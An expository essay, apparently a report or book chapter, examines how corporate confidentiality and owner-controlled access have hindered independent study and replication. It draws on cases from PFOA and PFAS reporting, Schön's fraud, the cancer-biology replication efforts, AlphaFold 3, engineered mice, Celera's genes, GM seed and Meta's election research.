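Outsiders may be unable to use a hazard study even after a company reports it. The three 1997 studies that the EPA found in DuPont's boxes tested how inhaled fluorinated chemicals affected rats. DuPont claimed the chemicals' names as confidential business information. The EPA therefore calls each one only a "perfluorinated chemical" in its public memorandum, although it counts all three studies as evidence of a substantial risk.

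A toxicologist who reads that description can't buy the chemical and repeat the experiment, look for it in a river or in people's blood, or compare its structure with those of chemicals known to be harmful. The EPA can do more, but then the public depends on the agency having enough time and staff. Companies have a legitimate reason for some confidentiality claims, because a chemical's name may tell rivals how to copy a product. Since Congress tightened the rules in 2016, companies have had to justify their claims, and most claims expire after ten years unless renewed.

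### The C8 Science Panel

The independent research that identified the diseases PFOA was probably causing began with a dispute over a farm. In 1984 a West Virginia family sold DuPont land that it used as a waste dump. The family later blamed chemicals from the site for illness and the deaths of almost 300 cattle, and settled with DuPont in 2001. Thirteen people then sued on behalf of everyone whose drinking water contained measurable amounts of PFOA. DuPont settled that case for $107 million in November 2004.

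*The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) describes how the settlement paid for research. The settlement created a panel of three epidemiologists to decide whether there was a "probable link" between PFOA and each disease it studied, meaning that a connection was more likely than not among the people covered by the lawsuit. Lawyers for DuPont and for the residents chose the scientists together, according to West Virginia University's *Science Panel*. Both sides had agreed in advance to be bound by the results. If the panel found a link, DuPont could not deny in later lawsuits that PFOA could cause that disease. If it found none, residents could not sue over that disease. Each side therefore had good reason to stop the other from choosing a partisan panel.

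A separate company, Brookmar, collected health data under court supervision. Anyone who had used contaminated water for at least a year at home, work or school was eligible, and 69,030 people took part over 13 months in 2005 and 2006. They received $150 for completing a survey and another $250 for giving blood. Brookmar checked many of the illnesses participants reported against medical records. The geometric mean PFOA level in their blood was 32.9 parts per billion, compared with a median of about 5 for the American population.

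To check its measurements, the project also had a second laboratory test duplicate blood samples. That laboratory found that the first laboratory's results from the early months were about 30% too high. The first laboratory attributed the error to faulty calibration samples, and Brookmar had about 25,000 blood samples tested again. If a company had measured the blood privately, outsiders probably could not have found such an error.

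The survey recorded most people's blood levels only once, when some of them were already ill, so by itself it was weak evidence of cause. The panel therefore carried out further studies, some of which followed people over time. By 2012 it had found probable links with six conditions:

- high cholesterol
- ulcerative colitis
- thyroid disease
- testicular cancer
- kidney cancer
- high blood pressure in pregnancy

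DuPont later settled more than 3,500 injury claims for $670.7 million, about 40 times the cost of its settlement with the EPA.

In 2008 Brookmar also gave researchers at West Virginia University the raw records, with names removed. One resulting paper, *Inverse association of colorectal cancer prevalence to serum levels of perfluorooctane sulfonate*, found that colorectal cancer was less common among people with more PFOS and PFOA in their blood. DuPont might have welcomed this result, though it doesn't mean the chemicals protect anyone. Independent access let researchers publish both this result and the findings that cost the company money.

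The panel reached its last findings almost eight years after the settlement and about sixty years after DuPont started using PFOA. It is a good model for funding independent research with a company's money without letting the company control the results. It is much less useful as an early warning. It required a lawyer who could obtain internal documents, a court that could make DuPont pay, and tens of thousands of people who had already drunk the water. It also studied mainly one chemical out of thousands.

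### PFAS data in 2025 and 2026

In December 2019 Congress ordered the EPA to collect data on the whole PFAS family. The agency's rule, completed in October 2023, covers companies that made or imported these chemicals between 2011 and 2022. They have to report what they know about production, uses, disposal, workers' exposure, and effects on health and the environment. Borst (2026), in *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*, describes the aim as the largest data set yet on the health effects of roughly 1,000 PFAS. The expected cost to companies was nearly $1 billion, according to Bergeson (2026), in *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?*

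Companies were supposed to start reporting in November 2024. The Biden administration moved the date to July 2025 because the EPA's online reporting system was not ready. The Trump administration moved it to April 2026, then delayed it again that month. EPA's *Modification to the Start of the Submission Period* (2026) requires reporting to start no later than 31 January 2027. EPA said it needed time to answer comments, finish changes to the rule and update its reporting system. In August 2026 a Democratic attempt to undo the latest delay failed in the Senate, 48–50. If the current six-month reporting period is kept, most companies will have until the end of July 2027, more than seven years after Congress ordered the collection.

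The data may also be less complete than Congress intended. In November 2025 the EPA (2025) proposed exempting imported articles, byproducts, impurities, chemicals made for research, and products containing no more than 0.1% PFAS. It argued that manufacturers are "least likely to know" about these activities. This is reasonable for a shop that imports coated jackets without knowing what the coating contains. It is less convincing for byproducts, because PFOA itself can form when other fluorinated chemicals break down. The exemptions would leave gaps in the data on activities that regulators also know little about.

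Companies can also ask the EPA to keep parts of their reports confidential, so outside toxicologists may not see everything the agency receives. The EPA has also struggled to describe the current state of the industry. *EPA Retracts Central Claim of PFAS Progress* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, reports that in September 2026 the agency retracted a central claim about its progress on PFAS and admitted that companies were still making and importing them.

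## Replication when code, data or samples stay inside a company

For decades, outside researchers had trouble studying PFOA partly because they couldn't buy a radioactively labelled version. One missing material can prevent a replication. Outsiders also need a full description of the method, suitable equipment, money and time. With the original data and code, they can look for errors in the analysis before paying for a new experiment.

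Companies often have commercial reasons to withhold these things, though university scientists often fail to supply them too.

### The Schön case at Bell Labs

Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön and his colleagues at Bell Labs reported that they could make organic materials behave as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Physicists elsewhere were excited, then frustrated when they couldn't reproduce the results, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002). (Lucent was then Bell Labs' parent company.)

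The failures proved little at first, because the technique might have been very difficult. Many of the experiments depended on a thin insulating layer of aluminium oxide that could withstand a strong electric field. Superconductivity required about 80 million volts per centimetre, but researchers such as Arthur Ramirez at Los Alamos National Laboratory had reached only about 15 million. Schön made his layers with a machine at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had done his doctorate. Anyone whose layer broke down at a lower voltage could not tell whether Schön's claim was false or his machine was better.

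Physicists found stronger evidence by reading Schön's papers. In spring 2002, people inside and outside Bell Labs noticed that graphs of supposedly different experiments looked alike. *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002) reports that the first suspicious graphs came from two papers in *Science* and one in *Nature*. Bell Labs' managers then appointed a committee of five, three of them from universities, to investigate.

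In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) examined 24 allegations about Schön's work and found misconduct in 16. They considered six others troubling but unproven, and found no clear link between the last two and a publication. They cleared all of his co-authors of misconduct. Bell Labs fired Schön and published the report.

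The committee could not repeat the experiments either. Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, reportedly because his computer was short of memory. He had no working devices left, and the machine in Konstanz no longer produced such good layers. The committee relied on processed data embedded in electronic drafts of his papers. One graph had two curves that were supposed to show a material's resistance under different conditions. When the committee divided one curve by 3.96, it matched the other at every point but one. An unpublished paper that Schön had circulated reported results so precise that they would have required about 5,000 measurements.

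This evidence was enough to prove misconduct, but not to show whether any of the effects were real. Only new experiments could do that.

### What Bell Labs' own checks missed

Schön made almost all the devices, took the measurements and processed the data alone. Beasley and colleagues found that none of Schön's coworkers had witnessed any of the most important results. Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author, had asked for more data and experimental details but never went to Konstanz to watch the work. Managers heard about some problems in autumn 2001 and blamed them on sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

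John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, recalled that its internal review had once been much stricter than review at universities and thought that some of the old procedures had been forgotten or abandoned. After the scandal, Bell Labs required researchers to archive their computer records and post manuscripts internally for comment. These changes make results easier to trace, but colleagues can still comment on a manuscript without having seen the experiment.

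Publication made Schön's fraud much easier to detect, because a physicist at another institution could compare graphs from several papers. If Bell Labs had kept the work secret, only its own staff could have caught him, and the people closest to him had trusted him for years. The company would probably have discovered the problem when it tried to make a product, but that might have taken much longer.

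Formal peer review did not catch Jan Hendrik Schön's fraud at Bell Labs. Donald Levy, a journal editor, told Physics Today that referees have to assume authors are acting in good faith. The fraud was discovered partly because publication gave the papers many expert readers, some of whom had spent months trying to repeat the results and had good reason to look closely. Times Higher Education reports that a few suspicious Bell Labs scientists raised the alarm with help from outside colleagues.

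### When companies tested academic biology

Drug companies have often tried to replicate academic findings before spending heavily on treatments based on them. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) describes ten years of such checks at the biotechnology company Amgen, where Glenn Begley had been head of cancer research. Amgen's scientists tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers and succeeded with six, or 11%. When they failed, they tried to contact the original researchers, exchange materials and repeat the experiments under those researchers' direction, sometimes in the original laboratory.

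Bayer, a German drug company, had reported similar trouble a year earlier. Its managers surveyed scientists working on early drug projects, and 23 laboratory heads described 67 projects from the previous four years, 47 of them on cancer. The published data fully matched Bayer's own in only 20–25% of projects. In almost two-thirds, inconsistencies delayed the project or, more often, ended it.

These companies had good reason to want accurate answers, since a false finding could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in failed drug development. But Amgen's 11% depends on more than whether results replicated. Its scientists counted a finding as confirmed only if it was robust enough to support a drug programme, and they also tested findings in additional cell or animal models, so a narrow result could be real and still fail. Amgen had also chosen papers that reported something completely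 new, which are more likely to be wrong. Bayer's scientists found that exact repeats failed too, so changing the experimental model didn't explain their failures. However, their figures came from employees' own accounts of their projects.

Outsiders could not settle these questions, because neither company identified the studies it had tested. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) adds that the companies, citing proprietary concerns, revealed very little about their methods or the difficulties they had. A biologist whose findings Amgen had failed to reproduce could not defend them in public, and a critic could not check whether Amgen had used the wrong cells. Readers had to take Begley and Ellis's main result on trust, even though Begley and Ellis had criticised academics for publishing incomplete data.

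The secrecy also made the findings less useful. Begley and Ellis wrote that some of the failed papers had inspired hundreds of others and led to clinical trials. Amgen knew which papers these were, but other researchers and patients did not. In the less prominent group of journals, the failed papers averaged 169 citations, compared with 13 for those Amgen confirmed. The contrast is weaker than it looks because Amgen confirmed at most four papers in this group, and one failed paper with 1,909 citations accounts for more than a third of the failed papers' average.

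### The open replication project in cancer biology

From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology attempted similar replications in public. Its organisers, the nonprofit Center for Open Science and the company Science Exchange, chose 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. Amgen had also tested 53 papers, but without Amgen's list, nobody outside the company can tell whether the two sets overlap.

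The organisers of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology published their plans before starting and paid independent laboratories to run the experiments. Of the 193 experiments planned, they completed only 50, which came from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) records what was missing.

| What the replicators needed | What they got |
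|---|---|
| Method | No paper described any of the 193 experiments fully enough to repeat it |
| Data | Some data were public for 4 experiments; for 131, the authors shared nothing |
| Analysis code | Nothing beyond the paper for 63 of the 78 experiments that reported statistical results |
| Materials | They requested special materials for 136 experiments; authors offered to share for 94 |
| Money and time | About $53,000 per completed experiment, and an average of 197 weeks from start to finish |

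An offer to share did not always help. In one case the replicators waited more than a year for a legal agreement covering a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, then made the plasmid themselves. Some experiments never worked well enough to test the original claim, even with the right materials and an expert-reviewed plan. One required at least 80% of the cancer cells to carry an added gene, and the replicators gave up after several attempts to reach that level.

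For positive findings reported as numbers, the median effect in the completed replications was 85% smaller than in the original experiments. Errington and colleagues counted a replication as a success if it passed at least three of five statistical tests. By that standard, 39 of 97 positive effects (40%) and 12 of 15 null effects (80%) replicated, or 46% overall.

This rate is higher than Amgen's 11%, but the figures aren't comparable. The project counted individual effects, several of which could come from one paper, and did not assess whether a finding could support a new drug. The experiments it managed to finish may also have been unusually likely or unlikely to succeed. The two sets of results agree only that many prominent findings in cancer biology were less reliable than they looked.

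The open project's main advantage is that other scientists can argue about the details of its experiments, which they can't do for the unnamed experiments at Amgen. Before one replication, reviewers accepted a plan to use cancer cell lines somewhat different from those in the original study. After the replication failed to find a significant effect, reviewers suggested that the different cell lines might be the reason. They could be right, and another laboratory can test their explanation because the cells, methods and data are public. Readers can also see that the reviewers raised this concern only after they knew the result.

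Most of these obstacles had little to do with trade secrets. Scientists had left out details, lost track of old data or moved on to other work, and some questioned whether replications were worth doing. University research can therefore be very hard to replicate as well. Better record-keeping and public archives would solve much of that problem, but they would not help when a company has complete records and decides not to release them.

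### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind had released the code for the previous version, which biologists had used to build many tools. For AlphaFold 3 it offered only a description of the method and a website limited to ten predictions a day. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that DeepMind initially said this arrangement balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests.

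In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected that outsiders could not test the AlphaFold3 paper's central claims. The AlphaFold3 website would not make predictions for new drug-like molecules. Turning the published outline into working code would take months, and training such models was becoming too expensive for universities. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

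*Nature* replied that publishing research from companies encourages sharing and verification, and that its editors could decide whether a paper had to include all its code. A critic in *Undark* doubted that anyone could verify the research without the tools.

After more than 500 people signed the letter, DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3 for academic use within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use only, and researchers had to apply for the weights (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*).

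By then other groups were rebuilding AlphaFold 3, and several open models, including Boltz-1 and Chai-1, came close to its accuracy. The OpenFold Consortium, led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University, launched another, OpenFold3, in October 2025. Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that an exact copy was hard to make because some important settings appeared in neither DeepMind's code nor its paper. In March 2026 the consortium also released its training data and training code. It reported results competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most tasks, although predictions for antibodies remained weak.

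Rebuilding a model is a stronger check on the method than running DeepMind's weights. Running the weights can confirm that this particular model predicts well, while a successful rebuild shows that the published ideas also work when other people use them to train a model. However, the consortium's claim is based on its own tests.

Access to the weights let outsiders look for weaknesses that DeepMind had not reported. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) took 285 known pairs of proteins and small molecules and altered the part of each protein that holds the molecule in place. In one version they replaced the amino acids there with the simplest one, which removes most of the attraction, and in another they filled the space with bulky ones. These changes should usually have moved the molecule, but AlphaFold 3 left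 it in the same position in more than half of the pairs it had originally predicted correctly. The researchers inferred the expected result from chemistry and did not make the altered proteins, but the changes were so drastic that the inference is fairly safe.

The finding suggests that AlphaFold 3 often recognises familiar patterns instead of working out the forces between atoms, so chemists should be careful with its predictions for unfamiliar proteins. It doesn't contradict the accuracy that DeepMind reported for real proteins. The test required four predictions for each pair, one original and three altered, or 1,140 in total. At ten a day, one user of the website would have needed 114 days, even if the website had accepted every molecule.

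Having the code and weights doesn't guarantee identical results. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 with the same inputs, settings and random seeds on different chips. AlphaFold 3 produces several candidate structures and ranks them. Switching between two generations of Google's AI chips changed the top-ranked candidate in 18% of 300 predictions, probably because small rounding differences can reverse the order of two candidates with almost equal scores. The structures hardly changed. Across the chips compared, the top-ranked candidate changed from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, in less than 4% of predictions, compared with about 10% when Pazienza changed the random seed. Researchers who can't reproduce a published prediction should therefore check which chip the original researchers used before concluding that the published prediction was wrong.

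Isomorphic has kept its next system, a set of drug-discovery models called IsoDDE, proprietary. Its 27-page technical report, released in February 2026, gives few details of how the models work. AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, but added that "we know nothing of the details". Critics of AlphaFold 3 could appeal to *Nature*'s rules on sharing code, but they have no similar argument against a report on a company's website. If journals enforce their rules more strictly, some companies may stop submitting papers to them. Outsiders would then get better evidence about the systems that companies still describe in journals and less about the others.

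### Google's chip-placement method

Another dispute over a Google paper in *Nature* lasted much longer. In 2021, Google researchers reported that an AI method could arrange the main blocks of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. The method places large blocks, such as memory, one at a time and learns from a score based partly on estimated wire length and crowding. Much of the evidence came from Google's own AI chips, whose designs are secret.

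Google released code for its chip-layout method in January 2022, but part of it was a compiled program that outsiders could run but not read. A group at the University of California, San Diego, including the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng, wrote an open version of that part and created public test designs. In 2023 the group reported that commercial software generally produced better layouts than Google's method. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that tries random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones, also often did better than Google's method.

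Google's researchers replied in 2024 that their critics had not run the method properly. They said the critics had used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested older types of chip. They also pointed out that the critics had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chip designs before it starts on a new one.

Skipping pre-training could matter a lot, because the method is supposed to improve with experience. But Google had pre-trained its system on private chip designs, so the critics could not have repeated that step exactly. In 2024 Google released a pre-trained version, which outsiders could test on their own chips. They still couldn't repeat the original comparison with human engineers without Google's private designs.

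The critics' results are good evidence that the public code, trained from scratch with moderate computing power, was no better than existing tools on public designs. They can't rule out that Google's method did better on Google's chips. Critics could answer the objections about computing power and training time by running the method longer on more machines, and the objection about older chips by testing newer types. But only Google could supply the designs needed to check its original result.

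### When a working product is enough

Google also replies that it has used the method in several generations of its AI chips. A chip with a bad enough layout would fail, run slowly or waste power, and engineers would notice quickly. This repeated use is convincing evidence that the method can produce usable layouts. It doesn't show that the method beats commercial software, because nobody outside Google can compare the finished chips with what other software would have produced.

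People can often rely on a product without repeating the research behind it. For example, once other companies could build transistors that amplified a signal, they had little reason to doubt Bell Labs' claim that the device worked. If other companies had tried to build Schön's devices, the devices would not have worked.

Outsiders can also test some secret systems by their results. In CASP, a regular contest, entrants predict the shapes of proteins before the organisers reveal the measured structures. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* credits such tests with helping scientists trust AlphaFold 2. Isomorphic could enter IsoDDE in a similar contest without revealing how it works. A good score would be strong evidence that it is accurate on the kinds of protein tested, but scientists would still not know how to build on the method or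 where it was likely to fail.

Using a product is a much poorer test of it when people can't see what would have happened without it. People with influenza usually recover whether or not they take Tamiflu, so no patient could have noticed that it shortened the illness by less than a day. Doctors needed to see all the results from trials with a comparison group.

Rare harms are also easy to miss. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient out of 10,000. A doctor who prescribes it to 500 people has about a 95% chance of never seeing a case (0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Sixty such doctors would expect about three cases among their 30,000 patients, and each doctor who sees one may blame something else. Someone has to collect the cases and compare them with the number expected among similar people who didn't take the drug.

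Slow harms are even harder to connect to a product, especially when they affect people who never used it. Cooks could see that food didn't stick to a Teflon pan, but they couldn't tell from using it that PFOA from DuPont's factory was in other people's drinking water and probably causing kidney cancer.

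## Research that needs the owner's permission

People looking for a rare or slow harm need skill and money, and may also need consent from the product's owner. A company can control who studies its product by licensing a patent, requiring buyers to sign a contract, or keeping data on its own computers. Access by permission means that research is possible only while the owner of the product, material or data agrees to it.

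An owner can refuse a researcher, allow some questions and not others, or ask to see the results before publication. Researchers who will need permission again have a reason not to annoy the owner. The effects of this control are hard to measure, because studies that nobody ran leave no record. The best evidence comes from cases where an owner's control ended for some research materials but not for similar ones.

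### DuPont's terms for engineered mice

Biologists study human diseases in mice with altered genes, and in the 1980s they learned to make such mice with the changes they wanted. Knock-out mice lack a chosen gene, while Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. With the Cre-lox method, researchers can switch off a gene in only one organ.

Patents covered all three methods, but their owners used them differently. The University of Utah never enforced its knock-out patent against academics. DuPont had invented Cre-lox, and it also controlled the Onco patent because it had helped pay for the Harvard research behind it. According to *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), academics in the 1990s needed a licence from DuPont to use either kind of mouse, had to report their progress to the company every year, and could not freely pass mice to colleagues.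 DuPont also claimed "reach-through" rights, a share of the income from any commercial product that scientists later developed with the mice, and asked for early review of papers that used Onco mice.

These terms applied even to mice that academics had made themselves. Engineering a new strain took at least 18 months, and a biologist who made one could not simply give some of the mice to another university. If the second university made its own, it might still infringe the patent. Few institutions signed DuPont's licence. Some scientists shared mice against their universities' rules, often in return for co-authorship. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit in Maine that breeds and supplies research mice, announced that it would distribute Onco mice without a licence, but the laboratory did not do the same for Cre-lox mice.

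The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, eventually negotiated easier terms. Its Cre-lox agreement, *Memorandum of understanding* (1998), took effect on 1 July 1998. The agency's director announced it that August after months of complaints from scientists, according to Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*. A similar agreement for Onco mice, NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999), followed a year later.

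Academics no longer had to pay for a licence or promise DuPont a share of later income. They filled out a one-page form and paid a small fee for the mice, as the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains. DuPont could still charge for commercial uses, as NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* emphasised.

DuPont thought its critics exaggerated. Its officials told CBS News around 2003 that nonprofit researchers without commercial ties could get free licences and exchange mice, and that 170 nonprofit organisations had signed up. They were speaking several years after the agreements, so this is weak evidence about access in the 1990s. Some scientists were still complaining that DuPont's terms made it hard to turn their research into treatments.

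### What changed after the NIH agreements

Murray and colleagues used the agreements as a natural experiment. They collected 2,171 papers from 1987 to 1998, each describing a new mouse. These included 28 Cre-lox mice, 102 Onco mice, 1,895 knock-out mice, and 146 mice with mutations that arose without genetic engineering. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations are a rough record of the research done with each one.

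Like the study of Bell's patents, this one used a difference-in-differences design. It compared the change in citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers after the agreements with the change for the other papers over the same years. In simplified form, the model was:

log(expected citations to paper *j* in year *t*) = *a*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>t</sub> + *c*<sub>age</sub> + *v* × *W*<sub>jt</sub> + *u* × *P*<sub>jt</sub>

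The first three terms account for each paper's popularity, the calendar year, and the paper's age. *W* equals 1 for a Cre-lox or Onco paper in the year of its agreement and the year after, when few studies begun under the new terms could have been published. *P* equals 1 for those papers in all later years, so *u* measures the lasting effect of the agreement. The estimate of *u* was 0.264, which means the papers received about 30% more citations than they otherwise would have (*e*<sup>0.264</sup> ≈ 1.30). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 47%.

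The researchers then split the citations by whether the senior author, institution, keyword or journal had appeared in earlier citations to the same mouse.

| What they counted | Change for those new to the mouse | Change for those seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% (not significant) |
| Keywords | +26% | −8% (not significant) |
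| Journals | +38% | +20% |

Much of the growth therefore came from newcomers and new subjects. Direct tests confirmed that the increase was larger in the first column than in the second for authors, institutions and keywords. A citation database assigned the keywords, so authors could not make their work seem more original by choosing unusual ones. The pattern makes sense because a laboratory already working with a mouse could carry on as before, while one with an untested idea had little reason to accept DuPont's terms for an experiment that might fail.

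The Cre-lox agreement raised citations to Cre-lox papers by 47% and more than doubled those from basic-research journals. The Onco agreement raised citations to Onco papers by 27%, with most of the increase coming from applied journals. The Jackson Laboratory had already been supplying Onco mice, so basic research on them was less restricted, but anyone hoping to develop a treatment still had to worry about DuPont's claim on the income. The 47% figure is less certain because it rests on only 28 papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 84%.

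The main threat to this result is that the NIH negotiated the agreements because scientists wanted the mice. If demand for Cre-lox was already growing unusually fast, citations might have risen anyway. Murray and colleagues found no significant rise before the agreements, but their year-by-year estimates were imprecise. When they let the Cre-lox and Onco papers follow their own trend, the initial increase shrank to about 15%, then grew by around 5% a year, according to a lecture by one of the researchers, Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*. The affected papers showed no sign of a different trend before the agreements.

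The 30% increase also doesn't measure how much extra science the agreements produced, because a biologist who took up a Cre-lox mouse in 2000 would probably have studied something else without it, perhaps a knock-out mouse. The affected papers received roughly 1,700 citations a year, so a 30% increase is about 500. Even if all 500 had been diverted from the knock-out papers, which received about 40,000 a year, those papers would have lost only about 1% of their citations, too little to distort the comparison. The agreements clearly gave scientists a wider choice of materials, but they may have added much less to the total amount of research.

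*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, again found more new researchers and more varied research. It also found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. People who defend strict patents worry that easier access will discourage invention, and this result is reassuring about new strains made with existing methods. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would pay to invent another method like Cre-lox if it expected to share it with universities. DuPont also gave up fairly little, since it kept its commercial rights. Aghion (2010) notes in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* that company patenting related to Cre-lox mice did not seem to change after the agreement.

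### Genes first sequenced by Celera

Much milder restrictions can also hold research back. Celera, a private company, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA and published a draft in 2001. The public project released its data within a day, for anyone to use. Celera let academics use its data free for non-commercial research, but they could not redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Celera's terms were expected to stop mattering by 2003, when the public project would have sequenced the same genes.

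Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with genes that the public project sequenced that year. By 2009, the Celera genes averaged 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

These raw gaps exaggerate the effect because part of the public project had deliberately targeted genes of known medical importance, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. After adjusting for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, Williams found reductions of 20% to 30% in research and diagnostic tests.

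Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. Williams estimated from this comparison that Celera's terms reduced the chance that a gene had a known link to a trait or disease by about 22% of the average, and reduced annual publications by about 45%. Williams summarizes the overall reduction as 20% to 30%, which fits most of the results but not the estimate for publications.

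The most convincing comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which genes it resequenced first. Annual publications on the two groups soon became similar, but scientists still knew less about the genes that had stayed under Celera's terms for an extra year. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research.

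It is less obvious why terms that let academics do research without paying had this effect. Williams points to the difficulty of negotiating. A company with an idea for a test might have to reveal it to Celera to get a licence. If it developed the test before negotiating, it would already have spent its money and would be in a weak position to bargain. Academics who hoped their work would lead to a product may have preferred genes without this problem.

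Celera's terms also have to be weighed against the company's contribution. After Celera announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. Williams measured the harm from restricting genes that Celera had already sequenced, not whether science would have been better off without the company.

Ownership doesn't always slow research. In a later study, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on human genes had, on average, no measurable effect on follow-on research. Utah's knock-out patent seems to have done little harm either, because the university didn't enforce it. So an owner's terms, and how strictly it enforces them, can matter more than whether it holds a patent.

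### Seed that buyers could not study

Farmers who buy genetically modified seed have to sign an agreement on how they will use it. A 2009 Scientific American editorial, *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?*, reported that the agreements of Monsanto, Pioneer and Syngenta had banned independent research for a decade. Scientists could buy the seed, but without the company's approval they could not legally test how well it grew, compare it with a rival's seed or look for environmental side effects.

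In February 2009, 24 scientists who study corn insects complained to the EPA, which regulates the environmental effects of these crops. They wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". Most of them stayed anonymous because they needed the companies' cooperation for their work. Their spokesman, Elson Shields of Cornell University, told the agency that companies gave or withheld permission according to how "friendly" or "hostile" they thought a scientist was. According to the editorial, companies had also sometimes allowed an experiment and then blocked its publication because the results were unflattering.

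The companies said they were protecting their intellectual property. This is a good reason to stop buyers from copying the engineered traits, and the editorial accepted it. But a scientist can measure yield or insect damage without learning how to copy either product, so it is a poor reason to ban a comparison of two seeds in a field.

The complaint came from scientists with a stake in the outcome, and neither they nor the editorial counted how many requests companies had refused. But selective permission can bias a field even if every published study is honest. Suppose ten teams want to measure a crop's yield and ten want to test whether it harms useful insects. If the company approves nine of the first group and two of the second, readers will see eleven sound studies, only two of which looked for harm. They may conclude that scientists have found little to worry about, when the company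 turned away eight of the ten teams that wanted to test for harm.

Registration would not fix this, because a scientist whom a company turns away has no study to register. A public record of requests and refusals would reveal more. The scientists' anonymity also makes the evidence harder to assess, because those who have been refused most often may be the least willing to describe it.

After the complaint, the American Seed Trade Association negotiated research principles with university scientists. The principles were meant to give scientists more independence while protecting the companies' property. Companies also made broad agreements with universities so that scientists would not have to ask permission for every study of seed already on sale. These agreements are much less useful for seed not yet on sale, even though a finding of harm at that stage could prevent the most damage.

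*Intellectual Property, Scientific Independence, and the Efficacy and Environmental Impacts* (Welsh, Glenna and colleagues, 2015) surveyed entomologists from universities, government and companies about whether the arrangement was working. It found that scientists still faced limits on research into the crops' effectiveness and environmental effects, and concluded that some public knowledge was probably being lost. The survey is good evidence that the principles did not remove the restrictions, but it can't show how much access had improved since 2009 because it has no comparable answers from before the agreement.

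### Meta's 2020 election studies

Researchers who study how social media affects politics need data that isn't for sale. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has records of what each user saw and can change what appears in their feeds. For the 2020 American presidential election, it let 17 outside academics design studies with its staff. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team.

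The academics on the project had stronger protections than the seed scientists. They took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over their papers' conclusions. Meta could check the papers for privacy and legal problems but had agreed not to block results it disliked. However, Meta's employees handled the raw data. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

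In one experiment, the researchers replaced Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with one that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 consenting users took part, including a comparison group that kept the usual feed. Over three months, people with the newest-first feed spent less time on Facebook and saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

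Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. Writing in *Science* when the papers appeared, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he did not think the project should be a model for future collaborations, and called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed and how its systems worked. Meta had little incentive to tell them everything, and they couldn't ask for data they didn't know existed.

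In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The changes were in force during part of the experiment, so the comparison group did not see Facebook's normal feed throughout. The critics estimated that the changes had cut untrustworthy news sources' share of views by about a quarter.

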